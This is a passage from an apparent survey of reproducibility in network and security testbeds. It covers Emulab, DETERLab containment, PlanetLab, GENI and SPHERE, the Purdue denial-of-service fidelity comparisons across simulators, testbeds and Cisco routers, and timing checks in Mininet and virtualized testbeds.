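Emulab's Frisbee tool sends one disk image to many machines at once, so the switch has to send the data only to the machines that are loading it. Calvin had bought a cheap switch without this function. The requirement was in Utah's documentation, which Laverell admits his group had not read carefully enough. The college's IT department lent them a better switch, and loading improved a little. The group then realised that the new switch still wasn't filtering the traffic, because it needed a program running on the router. They installed the program, but loading was still too slow.

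By then the group had nearly concluded that a small college could not build an Emulab. Then one of the Kentucky professors suggested that the network cards built into the PCs might be at fault. The students bought different cards, installed them in every machine, described the new hardware to the Emulab software and reinstalled everything, which brought a dramatic improvement.

The testbed worked as long as only one or two experiments were running, but it became very slow when a networking class began to use it heavily. A student who was both taking the class and working on the testbed tried to load a modified operating system onto one machine. Even with nothing else running, the load took six and a half minutes, and Emulab timed out. He suspected the main server's disk and found it was transferring data in the wrong mode. Fixing this made loading about ten times faster.

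The faults in the switch, the router, the network cards and the server's disk all produced the same symptom, and fixing one only exposed the next. A topology file from Utah would not have recorded any of them, since it describes the experiment and not the testbed's components. Calvin's group was lucky that its machines failed visibly. If the server's slow disk had only delayed programs that saved their results there, a visiting researcher might have reported the slowdown as a property of her software.

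Laverell's account is an informal history by a participant, with few measurements apart from the loading times. It does show how much work it takes to reproduce a testbed even with the same software. Someone who repeats a Utah experiment on another Emulab site is also testing how that site was built, so a different result could come from either the experiment or the site.

### Containment on DETERLab

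At DETERLab, one user's experiment could also harm people outside the testbed. Benzel and colleagues worried that malicious code might take over the testbed or escape to the Internet, that experimenters might steal each other's unpublished data, and that outsiders might see a security testbed as a tempting target.

DETERLab's main safeguard is that experiments run on a separate network with no route to anything beyond their own machines. Firewalls inside the testbed also block traffic from leaving an experiment, in case someone plugs a cable into the wrong port. These measures stop a worm that spreads by itself, but malware could also hide in the files a researcher downloads after an experiment. Intrusion detection software therefore monitors the testbed's Internet connection and the control network that researchers use to log in. The operators know which machines should communicate there,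 so they can write strict rules that cause few false alarms.

Almost any traffic inside an experiment might be legitimate. DETERLab's operators could require an applicant to describe how her experiment would behave. They could then load the description into the intrusion detection system and suspend the experiment if it strayed too far from it. They also asked every applicant what would happen if containment failed and why she thought so. When they assessed the answers, they allowed for mistakes.

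DETERLab's operators hired a team from Sandia Laboratories to attack the testbed. The team found several exploitable vulnerabilities, and the operators changed the configuration at once. Some of the weaknesses were specific to DETERLab's setup, so a review of the Emulab software alone would not have found them.

Some of these measures also made experiments more repeatable. For example, the testbed can overwrite a machine's disk with zeros before loading the next user's image, which protects the previous user's data and keeps her changes from interfering with the next experiment. Experiments also have no link to the Internet, so outside traffic cannot disturb them.

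Isolation made the experiments less realistic. A malicious program that looks up an address or asks a remote server for instructions gets no answer in an isolated network, so it may stop, wait or otherwise behave differently than it would on an infected home computer. A researcher can build imitation servers for it, but she has to guess how the real ones would respond. Safety also affected what the operators studied. They picked the old worm for their trial with live malicious code partly because most of the world had already patched against it, which would limit the damage if their precautions failed.

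In 2008, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues argued in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management* that such heavy containment "unnecessarily stifles research". They proposed that the researcher first limit her experiment in ways that do not affect its validity. The operators would then add any further limits needed for safety, knowing what the researcher's limits already guarantee.

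A researcher studying how infected machines receive orders from a controlling server needs the connection to that server but not the spam the machines send afterwards, so she can block all outgoing mail without spoiling her study. The operators might then allow the one connection, cap its rate and record everything that passes through it. Under the old rules, they would have had to choose between blocking all outside traffic and trusting her completely.

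The scheme depends on the researcher knowing which behaviour matters to her result. With an unfamiliar program, she may not know until she has watched it run. Opening a path to the Internet also brings back the variation that isolation removed, since the server that controls the malicious program may be gone by the time someone tries to reproduce the study. A recording of the original exchange would help only if the program makes the same requests again.

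### PlanetLab and the live Internet

PlanetLab's founders instead put their servers on the live Internet and let many users share each one. Each project received a "slice", a share of the processor, memory and network connection on every server it used.

By 2005, PlanetLab had 583 servers at 276 sites and was supporting 428 experiments. *Using PlanetLab for Network Research* (Spring, Peterson and colleagues, 2005) aimed to separate fair criticisms of the testbed from outdated or mistaken ones. The researchers had heard most of the complaints in conversation, because users rarely reported failed attempts and were reluctant to return to a system that had failed. Operators who rely on bug reports would have missed many of these complaints.

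Spring and colleagues accepted outright the criticism that "results are not reproducible" on PlanetLab. They replied that PlanetLab was meant to expose systems to real conditions, and that an hour-long experiment can only reflect the network during that hour. They advised researchers to repeat experiments, avoid busy servers and, where possible, run a service for months to see how it performs over time.

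They also admitted that the paths between PlanetLab's sites did not represent the Internet. Most of the servers were on research and education networks, which have high capacity and little congestion. Only 26 sites were purely on the commercial Internet. Services that exchanged traffic with outside users were exposed to a much wider range of networks, but researchers who measured only the paths between PlanetLab servers were using a network that was neither under their control nor typical of the Internet.

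Spring and colleagues thought the testbed's reputation for overloaded servers was out of date. Starting in February 2005, they ran a small program on each server that used as much processor time as the system would give it. Over seven months, the typical server had at least 20 percent of its processor available to a slice. Even in the week before a major conference deadline, 360 of the 362 running servers could offer at least 10 percent. This was enough for many projects, but poorly suited to speed tests, because the other programs sharing each server came and went.

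Sharing also distorted timing. When a packet arrived, the measuring program might have to wait for the processor before it could read the clock. Spring and colleagues collected 40,000 samples from 300 servers and compared the program's reading with the time the operating system received the packet. The median delay was 77 microseconds, but a few much longer waits raised the mean to 788. Researchers could avoid most of this error by using the operating system's timestamps, and Spring and colleagues recommended scepticism toward tools that didn't.

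Sending packets on schedule was harder. When they tried to send 11 packets one millisecond apart, all the gaps came within 3 percent of the target in only 20 to 40 percent of attempts. They suggested discarding the bad attempts and trying again. This works if the failures are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. But if attempts fail more often when the servers are busy, the ones she keeps will come mostly from quiet periods.

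She could not count on having the same servers either. About 30 percent were down at any given time, and on a typical day 15 to 20 servers failed while a similar number recovered.

In *Learning from PlanetLab* (2006), Anderson and Roscoe, two of the testbed's designers, wrote that nine decisions essential to PlanetLab's early success had become obstacles. Their main concern was that the testbed was not producing popular, long-lived services, but several of their points also explain why measurements varied. PlanetLab put no practical limit on the number of slices on a server. All the slices shared its physical memory, so one program that used too much could slow down all the others. Users typically chose the least busy servers, which spread the heavy programs evenly and left few of them lightly loaded. And since a site could use other sites' servers while its own were broken, it had little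 reason to fix them.

Anderson and Roscoe suggested reserving one server at each site for heavy users. They also pointed to RON, a smaller testbed whose operators had admitted only a few well-chosen experiments. RON could effectively run services that forward other people's packets, which PlanetLab could not do well. Admitting experiments more selectively would have made PlanetLab's servers more predictable, but it would have turned away many of the people the testbed was built for.

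The two papers largely agree about how PlanetLab behaved. Spring and colleagues believed that careful users could work around most of the problems, while Anderson and Roscoe wanted to change the rules that caused them. Good practice gave users better estimates of how their systems performed on a changing network, but it didn't let them repeat an experiment under the same network conditions.

Because PlanetLab was connected to the Internet, its experiments affected people who hadn't agreed to take part. In March 2005, an experiment with a programming error ran for 21 hours before the operators shut it down. Abuse reports came from 19 sites and kept arriving for two weeks. *Understanding and Resolving Conflicts on PlanetLab* (Peterson, 2008) describes six years of disputes among researchers, the institutions that hosted the servers, and Internet users with no connection to the project. To reduce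 these conflicts, the operators asked users not to probe random addresses or test one machine from many servers at once. This ruled out some realistic experiments on PlanetLab, even though it was the most realistic testbed.

### Advice to users of shared testbeds

By 2015, researchers in the United States could also use GENI, a federation of testbeds at many sites. Edwards, Liu and Riga (2015), in *Creating Repeatable Computer Science and Networking Experiments on Shared, Public Testbeds*, drew on their experience helping GENI's users. People on a shared testbed have to give machines back and set everything up again later, perhaps on different machines, so they should automate as much as they can.

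They support this with a calculation. Suppose a person has a 90 percent chance of getting each configuration step right, and the steps are independent. She will configure a machine correctly 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵) if it takes five steps, and 35 percent of the time if it takes ten. If one script carries out all the steps, she only has to run it correctly, so she succeeds 90 percent of the time with one machine and about 73 percent with three. If the testbed runs the script on all the machines automatically, she has only one manual step left.

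The 90 percent figure is an assumption chosen for illustration. Real mistakes aren't independent, since someone who misunderstands a setting will probably get it wrong on every machine. Automation makes the configuration the same each time, including any errors in the script, so the author still has to check that it is correct.

Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend changing one thing at a time, testing it, automating it, testing it again and saving the result. They also recommend tests that ought to fail. Most people check that two machines are connected by sending a message between them. On a testbed with a separate control network, the message may travel over that network instead of the experimental link, and the test will still succeed. If a researcher cuts the experimental link and messages still get through, she knows they are using the wrong network.

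The researchers illustrate the method with a study of how quickly routers learn about a failed link. In an earlier, similar experiment, one of them had used another testbed with a star-shaped physical network, and that shape had affected travel times on the virtual network built on top of it. For the larger study they chose GENI, whose physical network was closer to a realistic mesh. They could make this choice only because they knew the physical layout beneath the virtual network.

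Installing the routing software took about 40 minutes per machine, so Edwards and colleagues saved a disk image with the software already on it. They also recorded how they made it. Without that record, another researcher can run the image but cannot easily find out what is in it or rebuild it for newer hardware.

To let others repeat an experiment, they advise publishing the images, scripts, software versions, data and documentation, then asking a friendly colleague to repeat it using only those materials. This test takes little effort, and it comes closer to a stranger's experience than the Utah group's trial of its workbench did. They acknowledge that being able to repeat an experiment doesn't guarantee the same results or show that the original was sound. The testbed may also shut down. Operators later began closing the ExoGENI sites, which were part of GENI, because after nearly ten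 years the hardware had become too old to maintain with reasonable effort.

### From DETERLab to SPHERE

DETERLab's operators also decommissioned their old facility by late 2024 and moved its users to a new platform. According to DETERLab's instructions, teachers could transfer a class through the old website, and the two systems synchronized their students' accounts. Researchers had to apply for a new account and read the documentation for Merge, the software that replaced Emulab's.

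A closure like this makes archived experiments less useful. A DETERLab topology file from 2010 still records which machines and links the researcher asked for, but it was written for software that no longer runs there. To rerun the experiment, someone has to translate the file, choose an operating system that works on the new machines, and decide whether the old delays and loss rates mean the same thing on the new platform. The work may end up closer to replication than to reproduction.

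Merge separates the description of an experiment from the facility that runs it. A central service compiles the user's request and sets up the experiment on suitable hardware. Any laboratory can join if its equipment supports Merge's interface. This should make it easier to move an experiment when a facility closes.

The National Science Foundation is funding SPHERE, the successor to DETERLab. *SPHERE* (Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 general-purpose machines inherited from DETERLab and 144 new ones. The new machines have Intel, AMD and ARM processors with features that protect a program's memory from other software on the same computer. Researchers who study these features need particular processors, so a pool of interchangeable PCs would not be enough.

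The operators also tried to fix problems they had seen with repeating experiments on DETERLab. In ISI's *New 4-Year Construction Project To Create an Open Cybersecurity Testbed*, Terry Benzel, who had led the work on DETERLab, says that repeating an experiment is difficult, and that the new testbed, SPHERE, will let researchers archive their experiments publicly so that others can reuse them.

SPHERE's builders also want to capture the manual steps that a topology file leaves out, by automatically recording what users do as they explore. ISI's *Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation* describes this as part of an archive where researchers can package, store and share their artifacts, along with any reproducibility badges earned. Automatic recording spares users from marking each command they want to keep, as the Utah group's workbench required, but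 it also captures every false start.

SPHERE has separate portals for different kinds of user, including beginners, classes, researchers who run studies with human participants, and committees that check the artifacts behind published papers. These committees usually have to get someone else's software working quickly, often on machines unlike the author's. Using the author's testbed avoids much of this trouble, but it also hides any effects the platform has on the results. The SPHERE team plans automatic checks of whether an artifact is complete, gives consistent results and works on other platforms. The last check would expose these effects if the other platforms are different enough.

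The SPHERE team is also building a library of ready-made environments for experiments. On DETERLab, a researcher who wanted a realistic company network usually had to build one herself. Two groups that build their own may get different results because one network has more machines or busier users. A shared environment lets them compare defences under the same conditions. But researchers may tune their defences to the same few networks, and a defence that does well in those might fail in a real company.

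By 2026, SPHERE had opened to beta users. In August, Van Anderson (2026), in *CREASE on the SPHERE Testbed*, reported that he had built a prototype there of CREASE, a system that tracks where network packets come from. His team had developed it for another testbed, FABRIC, and wanted to know how general it was, so he began by trying to recreate his FABRIC network layout on SPHERE. Moving a working system to a different testbed is a harder test than rerunning it on the original, because hidden assumptions about the first testbed tend to break. But this was a proof of concept by one of the system's developers, who could draw on everything he knew about the original, while a stranger starting from an archived copy would have only what SPHERE had saved.

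## Controlled comparisons: the same experiment on different platforms

Getting a system to run on a second testbed, as Anderson did with CREASE, does not show whether the two testbeds give the same measurements. That requires running the same experiment on several platforms, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and comparing the numbers. A group at Purdue University did this with a denial-of-service attack, which deliberately overloads a network and so strains a platform more than most experiments do.

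### One attack on four platforms

*Emulation versus Simulation* (Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff, 2006) compared the ns-2 simulator with Emulab and DETERLab. The extended journal version, *Fidelity of Network Simulation and Emulation* (2008), added the Wisconsin Advanced Internet Laboratory (WAIL), which runs the Emulab software and offers researchers commercial Cisco routers.

The attack exploits the way TCP reacts to lost packets. A TCP sender limits how many unacknowledged packets it has in transit. It raises this limit, called the congestion window, slowly while no packets are lost and halves it when it detects a loss. An attacker who sends a short burst of packets every few seconds can cause a loss each time and keep the window small while adding little traffic on average. Other researchers had published the method in 2003. It suited a comparison of platforms because its effect depends on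 whether each burst makes a router drop a packet, which depends on the router's buffers, processor and network cards.

The network had two routers in the middle, a sender and a receiver on either side, and a machine on each side that could send or absorb the attack traffic. All the links ran at 100 megabits per second, and a round trip took 160 milliseconds. The Purdue group ran one long download, varied the pause between attack bursts, and repeated each testbed experiment ten times.

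They compared everything with a simple formula. Let t be the pause between bursts and r the round-trip time. The receiver acknowledges every other packet, so the window grows by half a packet per round trip, or by g = t/(2r) during a pause. If the window is W just before one burst, the burst halves it and the pause adds g, so it is W/2 + g just before the next. After many bursts, the window swings between g and 2g regardless of its starting value, and averages 3g/2, or 3t/(4r). Multiplying this average by the packet size and dividing by r gives the transfer rate. With a two-second pause, the window averages about 9.4 packets, and the download runs at about 0.7 megabits per second on a link that could carry 100.

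The formula assumes that every burst halves the window exactly once, that the sender never has to wait for a timer, and that no packets are lost between bursts. It is a useful baseline because it includes nothing about routers. If the real download is faster than the formula predicts, some bursts probably failed to cause a loss. If it is slower, the sender probably lost so many packets that it had to wait for a timer.

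In ns-2, the simulated download matched the formula well when each burst lasted at least one round trip and the routers' buffers held 50 packets or fewer. With buffers of 100 or 150 packets, a burst of that length was too short to do much harm. The researcher has to choose the buffer size, and the Purdue group chose 50 packets because the documentation for Dummynet, the program on Emulab's delay nodes, described that size as typical for Ethernet.

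### What the default settings did

For the first comparison in 2006, the group left the testbeds' machines at their default settings. On Emulab, the attack slowed the download about as much as the formula and the simulator predicted. On DETERLab, the attack slowed it much less, and when the pauses were long, the download ran at nearly its normal speed.

Emulab and the simulator agreed with each other and with the formula, but for different reasons that these curves don't show. Someone looking only at the curves would probably trust both. A router in ns-2 drops packets only when its output buffer is full, since the simulator gives it unlimited processor and bus capacity. The Emulab PC acting as a router dropped packets because it could not keep up with the number arriving. DETERLab's routers could keep up, and their results resembled a simulation with a buffer of 100 packets. Chertov and colleagues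 concluded that the testbeds matched the formula and the simulator only when the traffic overloaded the routers.

To investigate this result, Chertov and colleagues measured how busy the routers' processors were. The Emulab routers had slightly faster processors than DETERLab's and ran the same operating system image. They also handled traffic from a slower attacker that sent larger packets, which should have reduced their load. Yet one of the Emulab routers was far busier than the DETERLab routers, which always used less than 4 percent of their processor time. The group thought the network cards, buses and system software were the likely causes, but did not isolate them.

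The experiments were not quite identical either. In the main comparison, the attack packets carried 10 bytes of data on DETERLab and 100 on Emulab, because smaller packets would have made the Emulab runs take several days, which was hard to justify on a busy shared testbed. The group also couldn't use Emulab's default arrangement, in which one delay node serves two links, because the experiments overloaded the node. The operators of both testbeds quickly supplied a command that gives each link its own delay node.

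For the 2008 paper, the group replaced Dummynet on the delay nodes with other software, installed a newer Linux kernel and used different PCs. They also let the receiver accept far more data at once, so that the download could fill the link. To make the simulator more like the testbeds, they used Linux's own TCP code, added random variation to the timing of the bursts and limited the attack to 140,000 packets per second, the most their testbed machines could send.

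The order of the results changed as well. At 140,000 packets per second, the simulated download was usually the fastest, and Emulab's was mostly slower than both DETERLab's and the formula's prediction. With half-second pauses, Emulab's download almost stopped, and the sender sat idle for long periods, waiting for timers. When the group reduced the attack to 85,000 packets per second, Emulab's download ran faster than the formula predicted. The formula doesn't include the packet rate, which determined whether Emulab's routers were overwhelmed.

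Emulab agreed with the simulator in the 2006 paper but not in the 2008 paper. Both papers were probably right about the set-up they tested, but so much changed between them that they cannot show which change mattered. Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff (2006) had already warned in *High Fidelity DoS Experimentation*, the slides for a June talk, that one testbed can give different results before and after an upgrade.

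The largest disagreement appeared when the attack traffic flowed in the opposite direction to the download. In ns-2 this had almost no effect, and the download filled the link, because the simulated links carry each direction separately and handling a packet takes the simulated router no processor time. On Emulab and DETERLab, the graphs for the stronger attack show the download staying below 4 megabits per second at every pause up to four seconds, so ns-2 overestimated its speed by a factor of more than 20. The network card that received the flood had used up the PC's resources and starved the other cards. Someone who tested a defence only in the simulator would have concluded that attack traffic in this direction was harmless.

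### Device drivers and software routers

A device driver is the part of the operating system that communicates with hardware, in this case the network card. With the default drivers, the card interrupted the processor whenever packets arrived. At high packet rates, a PC can spend so much time handling interrupts that it has none left to forward the packets, a condition called receive livelock. A polling driver avoids this by checking the card at intervals and collecting packets in batches.

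The Purdue group installed Click to get polling drivers and more control over the routers. Click is software that lets a researcher specify a packet's whole path through a PC. In 2006, the group could use it only on DETERLab, because the Emulab machines they used lacked suitable network cards. The 2008 set-up used faster PCs as routers, but the combination was unstable on two processors, so the group had to rebuild the system to use only one. They also changed kernel versions.

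With these changes, the routers forwarded a continuous flood of more than 140,000 packets per second with minimal loss. An attack in the opposite direction to the download now did little damage. The download stayed above 70 megabits per second, whereas it had stayed below 4 with ordinary PC routers on the same testbed. The faster PCs and the software both contributed to this improvement, so the experiment does not show how much of it came from the polling driver.

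Click also let the group set the size of the router's packet queue, but this mattered less than the size of a buffer in the device driver that most researchers would never look at. A router with room for 256 packets in the driver and 50 in Click did much better than one with 80 in the driver and 250 in Click, even though the second could hold more packets in total. Chertov and colleagues found that the driver's default was 256 packets on DETERLab and 64 on Emulab. A researcher who ran the same topology file on both testbeds would therefore get different driver buffers without choosing to, and a paper that reported only the Click queue size would omit the more important number.

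Once the group knew the size of the driver's buffer, they gave the simulated routers buffers of 256 packets too. The simulator then agreed with the Click routers when the pauses between bursts were ten seconds or longer, so part of the original gap came from unmatched settings.

### Commercial routers

Many real networks use commercial routers, and WAIL let the group repeat the experiment on two kinds. The Cisco 3640 was for medium and large businesses and small Internet providers, and the Cisco 7000 series handled more traffic. The group first ran the download on each platform with no attack. A single transfer could in principle have reached nearly 100 megabits per second on all of them.

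| Routers | One download (Mbps) | Standard deviation | Nine downloads together (Mbps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulab PCs | 83.86 | 5.871 | 45.29 | 2.6 |
| DETERLab PCs, default settings | 88.28 | 0.082 | – | – |
| DETERLab PCs with Click | 90.83 | 0.054 | 91.6 | 0.28 |
| Cisco 3640, no filters | 83.3 | 0.0213 | 75.74 | 1.13 |
| Cisco 3640, with filters | 7.3 | 0.111 | – | – |
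| Cisco 7000 series, no filters | 24.99 | 4.53 | 89.83 | 1.03 |
| Cisco 7000 series, with filters | 6.37 | 0.179 | – | – |

The filters in the table block packets whose addresses do not belong on the network, and security guidance recommends them. On the Cisco 3640, they cut the download speed by more than 90% even without an attack, because they force the router to process each packet by a slower method.

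The 7000-series routers occasionally lost a packet, and the group suspected the hardware but could not identify the cause. A single download never reached full speed because it halved its window at each loss, but nine together filled the link because each loss slowed only one of them. Emulab handled one download well, but its PC routers began to lose packets when nine ran at once.

With no filters, the attack did much less harm to downloads through the 3640 than either the formula or the simulator predicted. The router dropped most of the attack packets at the port where they came in, before they could compete with the download. The 7000-series routers performed about as well under attack as without it. For these routers, the simulator overestimated the damage at short pauses. At long pauses, it predicted a transfer rate of almost 80 megabits per second in some cases, about three times what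 the real routers achieved with no attack. Slightly larger attack packets did more damage than slightly smaller ones on one of the two Cisco models, and less on the other.

### Operating ranges

The slides from June 2006 state the general lesson: "Simulators and emulators have operational ranges within which they are accurate." Outside that range, the platform's own limits start to determine the result. For a router, the most important limit is usually how many packets it can forward each second. Without filters, the 3640 could forward about 14,400 small packets per second and the 7000 series nearly 140,000, so an attack of 85,000 packets per second is within the 7000 series' range but far beyond the 3640's.

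Chertov and colleagues advise that a PC used to imitate a commercial router should have more capacity than the router, so that the researcher can slow it down to match. A PC with less capacity will fail before the router would, and the experiment will measure the PC's limits instead of the router's.

The group's own table casts doubt on the 2008 paper's suggestion that differences in hardware and default settings usually matter little in ordinary networking experiments and become dramatic only under an overload. Nine ordinary downloads were enough to push Emulab's routers out of their operating range, and the loss rate of the 7000-series routers distorted even a single download. An experiment without an attack can therefore leave the operating range, and a researcher may not notice, because a transfer rate of 45 megabits per second looks like a good measurement.

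To catch this, the experimenter can run the experiment without the attack, send a flood through the routers to find their limit, and record how busy their processors are during each run. The Purdue group did all three and wrote that they could not have judged whether a run was trustworthy from the transfer rate alone.

Their slides also say of the differences between testbeds, "There is no right or wrong, just specifics!" That is fair in that some real networks do use PCs as routers, so a weakness that appears on them may be real. But a company that wants to know whether its own network would survive an attack needs to know which testbed is most like that network.

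### Packing many virtual nodes onto one machine

Overloaded routers pushed the Purdue experiments out of range by accident. Emulab's developers then built a system that deliberately shares machines more tightly and tries to detect when the sharing has gone too far. The system, described in *Large-scale Virtualization in the Emulab Network Testbed* (Hibler, Ricci and colleagues, 2008), relies on the fact that many programs use only a fraction of a PC.

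Each virtual node is a FreeBSD "jail", a group of programs with its own files, network addresses and administrator account. All the jails on a PC share one operating system kernel, so each one adds little overhead. But nothing stops one jail from taking most of the processor or memory. Emulab never puts two users' virtual nodes on the same PC, so any overload comes from the researcher's own experiment.

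Putting several virtual nodes on one PC also must not change the route packets take between them. If a researcher places two nodes several hops apart and the software puts both on one PC, FreeBSD will treat both addresses as local and deliver packets directly between them, skipping the routers in between. The Utah group wrote a virtual network interface that prevents this and gave each virtual node its own routing table.

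The software then has to decide how many nodes each PC can hold. A researcher with a small network can first give each node its own PC, run her programs and click a button when the load looks typical. Emulab records how much processor time and memory each node uses, and uses those measurements to assign nodes to PCs in later runs. For a network too large for this, she scripts the whole experiment, and Emulab runs it and checks the processors, disks, memory, network traffic and interrupts for signs of overload. If it finds any, it rearranges the nodes and tries again.

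The experimenter can also supply her own check, consisting of a program that logs whatever she cares about, a summary of how her system should behave when it has enough resources, and a script that compares the log with the summary. Hibler and colleagues wanted virtual nodes to be "just real enough", and they argue that how real that is depends on the software being tested.

They tested the idea with 60 copies of a file-sharing program. With one PC for each node, the total download rate rose as popular files spread, then fell as everyone finished. With ten nodes on each PC, the curve looked the same. With 15 or 20, the peak was lower and came later. The emulated links did not cause the change. The cause was the disks, which all the nodes on a PC share, and some of them were busy 100 percent of the time.

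Another test had 69 clients repeatedly fetch a file from a web server. Emulab first ran the test on 74 PCs, one per node, and then packed all 74 nodes onto seven PCs. The server shared a PC with several clients, and some clients' rates dropped from 2.29 requests per second to 1.85. Emulab then raised its estimates of each node's resource needs by 20 percent, which gave the server more room. The rates returned to their original values, still on seven PCs.

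In a test that streamed video and audio to 20 clients, the longest gap between video packets grew from 91 to 470 milliseconds when Emulab packed the nodes onto two PCs. Spreading the nodes over six PCs brought it back to 92. A viewer would notice a pause of nearly half a second, but it would hardly change the average rate over a minute. Emulab's monitor averages over one second by default, so it could easily miss an overload lasting a few hundredths of a second. Hibler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not guarantee on-time events, and planned to look for ways to detect much shorter overloads.

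Large networks have a more basic difficulty, because their results can't always be checked against an unpacked run. The file-sharing and web tests had a run on separate PCs to compare with, but the group also ran BitTorrent on 310 nodes packed onto 74 PCs, and the testbed could not have given each node its own PC. For an experiment like that, Emulab can report only that it found no overload. The group gave the busiest nodes their own PCs and estimated what the clients would need from a smaller network, which seems sensible but assumes that each client behaves the same way in a larger one. The overload check also has to be repeated if the researcher changes her software, since the old measurements may no longer apply.

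An alternative is to slow the clocks inside the virtual machines. Hibler and colleagues describe DieCast, another group's system that does this. If ten virtual machines share a PC and their clocks run at a tenth of normal speed, each one seems to have a whole PC to itself. The experiment takes ten times as long, so the Utah group thought this approach less suitable for a testbed with a queue of users.

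### Checking the timing after a run

Virtual networks later became small enough to fit on one computer. Mininet, a widely used program, runs each host and switch as an ordinary process on a single Linux kernel. A kernel feature called network namespaces gives each one its own network interfaces and routing table. Mininet's developers have started as many as 4,096 hosts and switches at once. A researcher can share her whole network as a script that runs on a laptop, but its hosts and switches take turns on the same processor, so a switch may forward a packet late.

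*Reproducible network experiments using container-based emulation* (Handigol, Heller and colleagues, 2012) examines whether results from such a network can be trusted. The paper's version, Mininet Hi-Fi, limits each host's processor time and each link's speed. It also records when packets enter and leave the links, so a researcher can check after the run whether the computer kept up.

The check relies on the fact that a real link sends waiting packets back to back. A 1,500-byte packet takes 120 microseconds to leave a 100-megabit link, so waiting packets of that size should leave 120 microseconds apart. If the log shows that the link sat idle for 500 microseconds while packets waited, the computer fell behind. The researcher then knows not to trust the run and can try again with fewer hosts, slower links or a faster computer. On a gigabit link the same packet takes 12 microseconds, so a delay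 that hardly matters at 100 megabits could hold up dozens of packets.

Hibler's monitor measures how busy the machines are, and from that one can infer whether the experiment suffered. Mininet Hi-Fi checks the packets themselves, which is more direct and doesn't need a comparison run on separate machines. Handigol and colleagues used it to recreate published experiments on a data-centre variant of TCP, a system for spreading traffic over several paths, and router buffer sizes.

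But the check can only show that the emulated network kept to the timing the researcher specified, not that she specified the right network. A Mininet switch could pass every test and still not reproduce the Cisco 3640's severe slowdown when someone turns on address filters.

### Calibrating and combining platforms

One way to get the specification right is to measure real devices. Chertov's doctoral thesis, *A Device Independent Router Model* (2008), replaced the simulator's idealised router with one that has a limited number of servers handling packets and a limited queue for each output port. A test program sends traffic through a real router, measures the delays and losses, and calculates these limits for different packet sizes within a few hours. The program treats the router as a black box, so it needs no information from the manufacturer.

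Chertov checked the model against three types of Cisco router and one from Juniper. He found that their queues varied dramatically and that the model also had to represent competition for the connections inside the router. His earlier slides noted that a small change in a router's software can invalidate a model of it. A model that takes a few hours to calibrate can be recalibrated after such a change, but the researcher needs access to the router.

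Perez-Garcia, Siaterlis and Masera (2012), in *Designing Repeatable Experiments on an Emulab Testbed*, looked instead for settings that make results more repeatable. They compared three rules for choosing a pair of PCs on their own Emulab installation at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy. Under each rule, they ran 20 tests in which they sent traffic between the two PCs at rates of up to 100 megabits per second and measured how much arrived.

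When the researchers kept the same PCs, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was at most 1.63 percent. The maximum rose to 3.52 percent when Emulab could choose any PC of one type, and to 4.98 percent when it could choose from both types in the pool. Below about 20 megabits per second, results barely varied under any rule. This fits the idea of an operating range, since hardware mattered only once the network started losing packets.

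For the first rule, the group kept the same network running for all 20 tests. For the others, they released the machines and requested new ones each time, which could also change the delay nodes, since Emulab doesn't let users choose those. The increase from 1.63 to 3.52 percent therefore can't be attributed to the rules alone, because it includes the effect of rebuilding the network.

The results also show that a network can be repeatable and still be wrong. The researchers had asked for 100 megabits per second, but the delay nodes began dropping packets at about 20, and the graphs show less than 30 arriving no matter how much the sender sent. Twenty runs agreed on this figure to within 5 percent. The researchers had set one of the delay nodes' queues to only five packets, which may be part of the reason for the low throughput.

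They also tested Emulab's scheduled events by asking for two five-second bursts of traffic, 20 seconds apart. The standard deviation of the timing was at most about 60 milliseconds. That is negligible in an experiment with ten-second steps, but it is more than a third of the length of the 160-millisecond bursts in the Purdue experiments, where the attack program timed the bursts itself.

The choice of traffic generator made a larger difference. Tcpreplay, a popular tool that sends recorded traffic, took an average of 48 seconds to replay a 30-second recording, with a standard deviation of more than three seconds. TCPivo took 30.00 seconds every time. If researchers used Tcpreplay for background traffic, the traffic would vary between runs, and they might wrongly attribute the variation to the testbed.

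Other groups have combined platforms to make up for each one's limits. Flexlab, Utah's combination of Emulab and PlanetLab, makes the links more realistic but doesn't remove the limits of Emulab's PCs, so a router that drops packets on Emulab would also drop them on Flexlab. In 2017, Yang, Liu and colleagues connected Mininet's virtual networks to physical switches. The physical switches have the timing of real equipment, and the virtual part makes larger networks possible. A result then depends on which packets crossed which part, and the researcher has to know the limits of both platforms.

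### Where virtual and physical machines agree

All these comparisons measured speed or timing, but security researchers often care more about what a program does, such as which files it opens and which machines it contacts. Sandia National Laboratories uses virtual testbeds because they are cheaper and easier to rearrange than physical ones. In *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* (2019), Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues tested whether programs behave differently on the two kinds of testbed.

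The researchers used ApacheBench, a standard testing tool, to request fixed pages from a web server. They ran the tests on physical machines, virtual machines and containers, and varied the page size, network driver and bandwidth. Over three years they ran more than 10,000 experiments on three clusters and collected over half a petabyte of data. For each run they recorded the tool's own statistics, the network packets, and the system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file.

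The number of packets and system calls needed to transfer the same web page depended on the platform, mainly because testbeds varied greatly in how they did offloading. In offloading, the network card or its driver does some of the operating system's work. The sending card can cut one large block of data into packets, and the receiving side can combine several packets before passing them on. This changes the number of read calls the program needs to collect the page.

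The order of the calls hardly changed between testbeds. Crussell and colleagues summarised each run as a Markov chain that recorded how often each type of system call followed each of the others, and the chains had nearly the same structure on every testbed. In later experiments, many of the call sequences were identical once the researchers treated each loop of repeated reading or waiting as a single step. If a page arrives in three pieces on one platform and 12 on another, the program repeats the loop three times or 12, but it does the same things before and after.

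This suggests that a researcher can be fairly confident that a virtual testbed will show which steps a program takes and in what order, but should be much less confident in how long the steps take, how many packets they produce or how much load the network can bear. For example, a finding that a program contacts a server after reading a certain file would probably hold on a physical network, but the finding that it does so within 40 milliseconds might not.

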